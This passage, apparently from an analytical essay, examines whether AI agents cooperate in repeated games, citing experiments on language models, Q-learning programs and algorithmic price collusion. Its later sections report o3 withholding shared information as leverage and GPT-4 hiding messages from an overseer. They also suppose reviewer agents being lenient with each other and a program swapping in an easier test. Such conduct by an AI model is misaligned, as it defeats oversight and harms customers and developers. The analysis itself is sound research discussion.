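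The corrected data also give some evidence on whether OpenAI's small models defect out of habit. GPT-5 Mini, the next size up from GPT-5 Nano, made nearly a fifth of the valid moves, so the average cooperation rate could not have stayed near 90% unless GPT-5 Mini cooperated in at least a third of its moves. In Affonso's experiment, where the length was known, it cooperated only 6% of the time. We would expect this kind of difference from a backward inducer but not from a habitual defector. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two experiments had different opponents and the players in the audited games could also exchange promises.

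### Newer versions play differently

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two early language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, cooperated more than people in hundred-round games and seldom retaliated when their opponents defected only occasionally. GPT-4 was much less forgiving and in effect played grim trigger.

Affonso also found large changes between more recent versions. The table lists models of the same size or product line from older to newer, with how often each cooperated across all the cooperation games.

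| Product line | Cooperation, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50%, GPT-4.1 39%, GPT-5 6% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8%, Gemini 2.5 29%, Gemini 3 57% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56%, Gemini 3.1 36% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69%, Claude 4.6 71% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70%, Claude 4.6 72% |

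Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models, from 50% to 1.5%, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller kind of model. Between Mini models the fall is eightfold, which is still large. Cooperation among OpenAI's full-size models fell and then rose again, so there is no steady trend towards defection. Cooperation also rose among Google's Flash models over roughly the same period that it fell among OpenAI's Mini models.

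Final-round cooperation can also change between model versions even when the overall cooperation rate barely does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about equally often overall, but Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of final rounds and Sonnet 4.6 in 59%.

These differences come partly from the opponents each model faced. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative, because Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, cooperated only about 40% of the time. But Haiku's opponents also cooperated less, in half of the rounds, compared with 72% for the opponents of Claude Opus 4.6.

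After round 1, Haiku cooperated 37% of the time and Opus 68%. If Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection at its usual rates but had met as much cooperation as Opus did, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, by a rough calculation that is not in the paper. Nearly half of the gap may therefore reflect the opponents. This may overstate their effect, since a more cooperative model also brings out more cooperation in others.

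All the companies in the table have since released newer models. The changes so far have been too large and irregular to predict how those models would play.

### Does better reasoning reduce cooperation?

A model that reasons well should more easily see why a selfish player defects in the last round, or in a one-round game. Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Teo cites two 2025 papers, one by Li and Shirado and the other, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which both found that models trained to reason contribute less in games with a shared pot. The near-total defection of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with this, as is Teo's own finding that larger Qwen models settled on slightly lower contributions.

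Comparisons between models are hard to interpret, however, because the models differ in much more than their ability to reason. Affonso tested three pairs of more similar models, each with one that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. The reasoning models did better on games that test strategic thinking. They cooperated about as much as their counterparts in two of the pairs and more in the third.

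| Pair (without and with extended reasoning) | Overall cooperation | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8%, 39.3% | 68.5%, 67.9% | 5.1%, 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5%, 26.5% | 54.0%, 50.1% | 11.1%, 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 31.0%, 36.6% | 54.8%, 50.7% | 8.8%, 22.8% |

The third pair is less encouraging than it looks because DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 only by being more willing to cooperate with an opponent who had just defected. It was less likely to return cooperation, as were the other two reasoning models. These differences are small, between about half a point and four points, but returning cooperation matters most for the reputation argument.

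DeepSeek-R1 also cooperated in more than a third of Affonso's rounds, but almost never in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The two experiments used different games, instructions and opponents, so neither rate can be a fixed property of the model. In Zheng's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used extended reasoning and still cooperated about two thirds of the time when the game's length was uncertain, so reasoning before answering cannot by itself explain how o1 and DeepSeek-R1 behaved.

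*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports failures of cooperation that good strategic reasoning cannot explain. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that required information held by other copies. Each copy had instructions to maximize the group's total revenue, and it lost nothing by sending information. No copy gained by refusing to help, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma.

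OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, while o3-mini, a weaker model, completed 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. General ability had almost no correlation with performance across the eight models in the experiment.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When software made all the requests and o3 only had to respond, it reached 15%, mainly because it did not share what it had. A small payment for sharing helped models with this problem. Without a payment, a selfish player has no reason either to share or to refuse, so the improvement would make sense if the models were attending to their own payoffs instead of the group's.

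These results do not support a general rule that better reasoning reduces cooperation. Better reasoning can help a model find the argument for defecting in a short game more quickly, but whether the model acts on that argument seems to depend on how its developers trained it. In a long game against a player who will probably reciprocate, a model that reasons well would cooperate until near the end, so the models that always defect are not the best reasoners.

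### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

Programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards, are a much closer match to the small machines in the limited-memory argument than language models are. Economists have used Q-learning to study whether pricing software might learn to keep prices high. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learning programs with people in a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end.

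Their basic program remembers only the last round, so it can distinguish four situations: both players cooperated, both defected, or one of them defected on the other. For each situation, it keeps an estimate of how much it will earn in the long run from cooperating and from defecting. It usually picks the move with the higher estimate, but sometimes moves at random to explore. After each round, it revises the estimate for the move it made:

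new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (payoff + *d* × best estimate for the next situation),

where *d* is how much the program values the next round compared with this one. The random moves become rarer over time. Training ends once neither program has changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in all. Each program is then a finite automaton that needs at most four states.

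Kasberger and colleagues tested three payoffs for mutual cooperation and four values of *d*. People cooperated more than the basic programs in all twelve combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest with *d* = 0.75 and the middle payoff, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the programs less than 1%. Grim trigger could have sustained cooperation there, but the programs did not learn it. With much more exploration, the programs cooperated slightly more than people when the future mattered enough and the payoff for cooperation was high enough, but usually less otherwise.

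These games do not test Neyman's theorem, because they have no known last round and a program therefore has no reason to count rounds. Neyman's players also choose the best machine they are allowed, whereas these programs have to find a good one by trial and error. They might never discover that cooperation benefits them if their early attempts at it go badly.

When the programs did learn to cooperate, their strategies often differed from people's. Both used tit-for-tat, but people also used grim trigger, which the programs hardly ever learned when they trained with a single partner. Many of the programs learned win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After a single defection, two such programs both defect once and then return to cooperation.

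Apart from its opening move, this is the machine in Rubinstein's example of cooperation between players who are penalized for every state they use. Some programs learned a stranger rule, cooperating only if both players had defected in the last round. Two programs using this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, a pattern that Abreu and Rubinstein's theory also allows. The resemblance is interesting because Q-learning programs face no penalty for using more states.

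The programs' strategies also depended on their training partners. When Kasberger and colleagues regularly gave the programs new partners from a larger group, the alternating rule disappeared and grim trigger became common.

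## Do the assumptions behind the results hold for AI agents?

AI models change too quickly for their measured behaviour to show how future agents will treat each other. The theory could offer a more lasting reason for optimism about cooperation, since it applies to any players who fall slightly short of perfect rationality, but only if its other conditions hold. AI agents differ from people in ways that affect those conditions. An agent may be able to find out exactly which model it is dealing with, it may be dealing with a copy of itself, and it can keep a perfect record of every move.

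### The case for reassurance

If developers could make even a small share of agents reciprocate reliably, many others might cooperate out of self-interest. By the simple threshold from the reputation argument, defecting throughout a 1,000-round game stops making sense once the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player is above one in a thousand. Selfish agents then have a reason to behave like cooperative ones until near the end.

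Developers can also produce committed cooperators on purpose. Experimenters work with whatever dispositions their human subjects have, but a company can train a disposition into a model and then run millions of copies. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did, which suggests that training matters a great deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes simple learning agents that cooperated more when they put more weight on future rewards or disliked unequal outcomes. It also suggests changing the training data to make agents less vengeful, or less inclined to treat every interaction as a contest that only one side can win.

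### The case against

The main worries about conflict between advanced AI systems do not depend on whether the systems are slightly irrational. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why highly capable systems might fight when all of them would prefer a settlement. An agent may be unable to prove its strength or credibly promise to keep a deal. Two agents may make incompatible demands, and some agents may want to harm others. Better ways of disclosing information and making commitments would help agents prove their strength and keep their promises, but would not by themselves prevent incompatible demands or remove the desire to harm others.

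One player's private information leads the players to cooperate in the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues, but in bargaining, private information can lead both sides to hold out, since each hopes the other will give in.

Even agents committed to cooperating can fail if they follow different rules. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies failed in 2. Agents with time to talk could easily agree on a side, but agreeing on a fair share of a profit is harder. Two agents committed to different ideas of a fair share might each see the other's honest offer as a betrayal.

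An agent that can bind itself to return cooperation can usually also bind itself to carry out a threatened punishment. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system that would launch nuclear missiles automatically if the country's leaders could not respond. Perimeter was a mechanical committed type, and its threat was credible because nobody would be there to reconsider. That also made a false alarm more dangerous.

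The evidence on how current models bargain is mixed. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, o3 often described the information it was supposed to share as leverage, and in one case as "a great bargaining chip". A model's written reasoning may not be the cause of its choices, but o3 did withhold information. By contrast, the models in Affonso's experiment made modest demands when they divided money with each other. Their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, so most of their demands were compatible. How much a model asked for had little to do with how often it cooperated, so training a model to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma may not make it a more generous negotiator.

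These objections do not disprove the 1982 theorem, but they limit where it is useful. It applies best when both agents know what cooperation would look like and the only obstacle is the temptation to cheat.

### Is there a known last round?

A small dose of irrationality solves a problem that arises only if the players know which round is last. Many AI agents will not know, such as a purchasing agent that orders from the same supplier every week with no agreed final order. In the running example, two fully rational agents with unlimited memory can cooperate as long as there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round, so the results about reputation and memory add little in such cases.

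Even a fixed contract may not have a real last round. Suppose two agents have a ten-round contract and will renew it on the same terms with probability *e*, with the same chance of renewal each time after that. If they always cooperate, a renewal is worth 10/(1 − *e*) points to each. Defecting in round 10 gains half a point, but under grim trigger it makes any renewal worthless. The agents therefore do better to cooperate if

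10*e*/(1 − *e*) > 0.5,

which means that *e* is above about 4.8%. A one-in-twenty chance of renewal is enough, and neither agent needs any doubt about the other's rationality.

Some agents will face a definite end. A user might hire one for a single project, or a company might announce when it will retire a model. The company would still have a reason to keep that model honest until then if customers judge the next model by it.

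However, an open-ended future makes cooperation possible but not certain, because the folk theorem also allows constant defection and exploitation. Agents trained to start by cooperating might steer their partners towards a good equilibrium, though the theory does not guarantee it.

### Partners who can find out what they face

Column cooperates in the 1982 model because he cannot tell whether Row is committed. An AI agent may be able to identify which AI model it is facing, and could then play thousands of practice games against that model before the real one.

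Knowing the other player's type can greatly reduce cooperation. Suppose that in a game of 1,000 rounds, Row has a 10% chance of being a tit-for-tat player and is otherwise rational. If her type is hidden, the bounds of Kreps and colleagues guarantee at least 764 rounds of mutual cooperation, whichever type she is. If her type is common knowledge, Column cooperates for 999 rounds with a tit-for-tat Row and for none with a rational one, an average of about 100 rounds.

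The knowledge has to be public to have this effect. If Column secretly recognizes that Row is rational, she will keep up her act and he will benefit from it, as in the three-state example. A public register of agents would therefore threaten this kind of cooperation more than a private test would.

A committed cooperator can gain from being recognized. In a ten-round game, if both players know that Row plays tit-for-tat, Column cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last. Row gets 8 points and Column 10.5. If both know that Row is rational, each gets 0, so a rational Row would become a tit-for-tat player if she could prove it. But an agent known to cooperate whatever its partner does would lose 10 points while its partner made 15. Hammond and colleagues warn that other agents can exploit an inflexible commitment to cooperate. They compare it to the restaurant chain Red Lobster's offer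 of unlimited shrimp, which some people blamed for the chain's bankruptcy.

In practice, a partner that identifies a model would rarely know its type for certain. The same model can cooperate much more or less depending on how the rules are worded, and the partner may not see the private instructions the model's user has given it. The partner would usually learn only how often the model tends to reciprocate. If that rate is well above 10%, constant defection is a mistake even in a ten-round game.

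A predictable model can also stop cooperation from unravelling. Suppose a model always reciprocates through round 9 and defects in round 10, and its partner knows this. The partner will defect in round 9. A rational player would anticipate this and defect in round 8, but the model will not change its play until someone retrains it or changes its instructions. Until then it is a committed type, even if its written reasoning is entirely selfish.

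If agents can read each other's code, they can cooperate even when neither doubts that the other is rational and both know which round is last. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates in every round if the other program is identical and otherwise always defects. Two players who submit this program get 10 points each in a ten-round game. A player who submits anything else against it faces constant defection and gets at most 0, so each does best to submit it if the other does. Economists and computer scientists have studied such programs since the 1980s. Requiring identical code is impractical, because even a change that doesn't affect how a program plays would end cooperation. Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that predict each other by simulation instead, but say that this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet.

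They also propose giving each agent a unique identifier, so that others can look up its record. An agent that betrays one partner in round 10 would then have more trouble finding another. Identifiers would remove some of the doubt that sustains imitation, but they would also make an agent's conduct in the current game affect its later ones. Identifiers seem likely to help agents that will have many partners, but could do harm in an isolated game.

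### Copies of one model

When two copies of a model know they are playing against a copy, each can learn about the other by considering itself. If one is selfish and rational, so is the other, and each can infer that the other has reached the same conclusion. Copies could come close to having the common knowledge of rationality that theorists normally have to assume. Two selfish copies might therefore be the players most likely to defect in every round.

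One can also argue that the copies should cooperate, even in the last round. Each may reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, it can expect cooperation in return. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. If the copies choose alike with probability *q*, then with the usual payoffs an agent that judges its options this way expects *q* − (1 − *q*) from cooperating and 1.5(1 − *q*) from defecting. It cooperates if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

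Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting gains at least half a point whatever the other copy does. The theory of repeated games does not resolve this dispute, and the answer for AI agents may depend on which way of reasoning they learn in training.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. Two models played 20 rounds. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Every point in the pot returned 0.8 points to each player, so a player lost 0.2 points for each point it gave. Long and Teplica told the models that they were playing against either another AI agent or themselves. In fact, GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3. The table shows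 how many more points per round the models gave when told they were playing against themselves.

| Model | Original wording, told to pursue the common good | Original wording, told to be selfish | New wording, told to pursue the common good | New wording, told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
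| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the original wording, models told to be selfish gave two to three points more to a supposed copy, as superrationality would suggest. But models told to pursue the common good gave less, which superrationality does not explain. Most of the effect disappeared in a second experiment, where Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round or asking for written reasoning. Claude had sometimes commented suspiciously on the repeated reminders, once counting seven of them. These results are weak evidence that the models were reasoning about copies.

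Copies also share a reputation. If one copy betrays its partner in the last round, people may expect the same from every copy. The company that sells the model has a strong reason to prevent such betrayals, much as the chain store has a reason to fight its first competitor. A copy working for one user may not, because the betrayal helps that user and most of the damage falls on others. The company can solve this through training, but a rival who discovers how to exploit one copy can exploit them all.

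### Does an AI agent have limited memory?

In the limited-memory argument, a machine's memory is the number of states it can be in. Computer memory is usually measured in bits, and *m* states take log₂ *m* bits, so a machine with an enormous number of states can need very few bits.

| What the machine can do | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Play tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 |
| Count to 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
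| Use the most memory that Neyman's 1985 theorem allows in a million-round game, with *k* = 10 | 10⁶⁰ | about 200 |
| Reach the size at which only defection is an equilibrium of a 1,000-round game | 2⁹⁹⁹ | 999 |

The 999 bits in the last row are one bit for each of the other player's moves before the last round. That is only about 125 bytes, which would fit in a text message. A full record of both players' moves takes twice as much. The exponential growth in the number of states that Neyman has to rule out means only that memory, measured in bits, grows in proportion to the length of the game, as it does when an agent keeps the transcript.

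Language models usually receive the transcript of the game as part of their input. A model that can read 100,000 words at once, or about 600,000 characters, can take in the complete history of a 60,000-round game at ten characters a round. Its memory is therefore not limited in the theorem's sense. Its partner could not stop it from counting rounds by giving it random sequences to remember, because it would have room for both the sequences and the count.

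A fixed memory is small relative to a long enough game. At one byte per character, 600,000 characters is 4.8 million bits. Under Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's condition, with the same allowance for lost payoff as before, the game would need more than 600 million rounds for that memory limit to make cooperation an equilibrium. Trading programs might interact that often, but they can also save records to disk.

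It may be hard to impose a memory limit on an agent that would benefit from getting around it. In *Let's Talk About "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger (2019) recalls hearing of a learning agent without memory that stored information in its surroundings, though he could not track down the example. An agent that cannot count rounds internally might still write the number down somewhere, or work it out from the date on an invoice.

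A limit on program size might still matter. In 1986, Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson studied players who could store the whole history of the game and take unlimited time, but whose programs could have only a limited number of internal states. Their results suggested that such players could come close to full cooperation in equilibrium. This avoids the objection about transcripts, but the program must still be small compared with the game. A large language model has billions of parameters, far more than the rounds in almost any game it will play.

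In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass charge players for computing instead of limiting how much they can compute. This seems more realistic for AI agents, since users pay for each word an agent produces. Suppose 1,000 words of reasoning cost one cent. An agent that needs that much reasoning to decide whether to defect in the last round should not bother if the half point at stake is worth less than a cent. But a developer can work out the answer once and include it in the agent's instructions for every later game, so this kind of cooperation would probably be limited to very small stakes and to agents whose developers hadn't considered the question.

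Memory limits therefore give little reason to expect AI agents to cooperate. The reputation argument is more promising because it does not depend on the players being forgetful or slow.

### Will more capable agents stop cooperating?

Krueger's essay is about what he calls the convergent rationality thesis, the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. He defines a rational system roughly as one that will use any available means to reach its goal. For example, a program that learns to label pictures could improve its score by replacing the test with an easier one. In Krueger's experience, such programs do not try this even when they could, but the thesis predicts that they eventually would, given enough ability and pressure. If agents also lost every habit that kept them from defecting, and all of them knew it, cooperation in games with a known end would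 unravel.

Some evidence supports the thesis. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger language models come closer to valuing a gamble as an ideal decision maker would, at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Competitive pressure could also bring agents closer to this ideal if users drop those that pass up easy gains. But this pressure may be weak in a long prisoner's dilemma, because a tit-for-tat agent gives up only half a point over the whole game against a partner who reciprocates.

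Krueger suspects that the strong version of the thesis is wrong, partly because developers can choose to build systems that ignore certain options. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give another reason for doubt. They asked several models the same questions at least 30 times each and measured how much of the error was consistent and how much varied between attempts. A model that always gives the same wrong answer makes consistent errors, as an agent pursuing the wrong goal might. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied. In one family of models, the errors of larger versions were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The tasks had correct answers and did not include games between agents, so the results apply only indirectly here.

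*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible, because a model can have orderly preferences and still make erratic mistakes when it acts on them. But the reputation argument needs a different kind of irrationality, in which a player reliably follows a rule. If two grim-trigger players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, the chance that they are still cooperating after 100 rounds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Mistakes also give a selfish agent an excuse, since its partner cannot be sure that a defection was deliberate.

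Whether greater rationality would end cooperation depends on why an agent cooperates. A reply to Krueger's essay describes a hypothetical agent that is rational except for an unshakeable belief that 51 is prime. If it designs a successor, it has no reason to build in this belief, because it thinks any intelligent agent will discover that 51 is prime, and so the successor will discover that it isn't. Similarly, an agent that cooperates in the last round only because it hasn't noticed that no rounds follow may have successors that notice. But an agent that wants to return cooperation has good reason to give its successors the same wish. Rationality, in the sense of consistent preferences, does not require an agent to want only its own points.

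A selfish agent may also have reason to keep a commitment to tit-for-tat. If its partners can see what kind of player it is, it would lose their cooperation by removing the commitment.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that groups with more reasoning models earned less over repeated games, so better reasoning does not always bring better results. This does not prove that any individual model chose badly, because a selfish player can gain while the group loses. The result is also what we would expect, though, from models that have learned why defecting earns more in a single round but not why cooperating earns more over many.

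More capable agents will probably lose the cooperation that comes from overlooking the last round. They could still cooperate because of their goals, a visible commitment or a game with no known end. Even perfectly rational agents can cooperate in a long game with a known end if their rationality is not common knowledge.

### Whom does the cooperation serve?

Cooperation between agents can be bad for everyone else. For two competing sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other, so their customers are better off when the sellers defect.

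From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices in response to competitors and other conditions. Research by Stephanie Assad and others found that the software raised stations' margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues, who cite this research, think it strongly suggests that the programs learned to collude. The evidence is indirect because it comes from margins, not from the programs themselves. Collusion is also not inevitable, since the simple learning programs in Kasberger and colleagues' experiments often failed to cooperate when they could have.

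Petrol stations compete with no known last round, so their software can keep prices high without any irrationality. But the reputation argument implies that a known last round might not protect customers either. If two suppliers compete in 1,000 auctions, a small chance that one of them runs software committed to matching high prices could keep prices high in most of the auctions. Customers would then pay more because of the same doubt that seems reassuring when two agents share useful work.

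Regulators may therefore want to make cooperation harder in some markets. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which traders found it harder to collude when they could change prices only in larger steps, and other work that reduced collusion by making pricing programs learn separately. Banning messages between agents may not be enough. Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which GPT-4 disguised messages as ordinary text and got 26% of them past an equally capable overseer, and later models are much more capable.

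The same problem arises when developers use AI systems to check each other's work. Suppose two agents review each other's code 1,000 times, and each scores better if the other overlooks its mistakes. Overlooking a mistake counts as cooperation here, and the developer wants both agents to defect by reporting mistakes. Pairing each agent with a new, anonymous partner for every review would remove most of the selfish reason to be lenient. It might not help if all the reviewers are copies of one model, because they could be lenient with each other even if they had never met, or miss the same mistakes.
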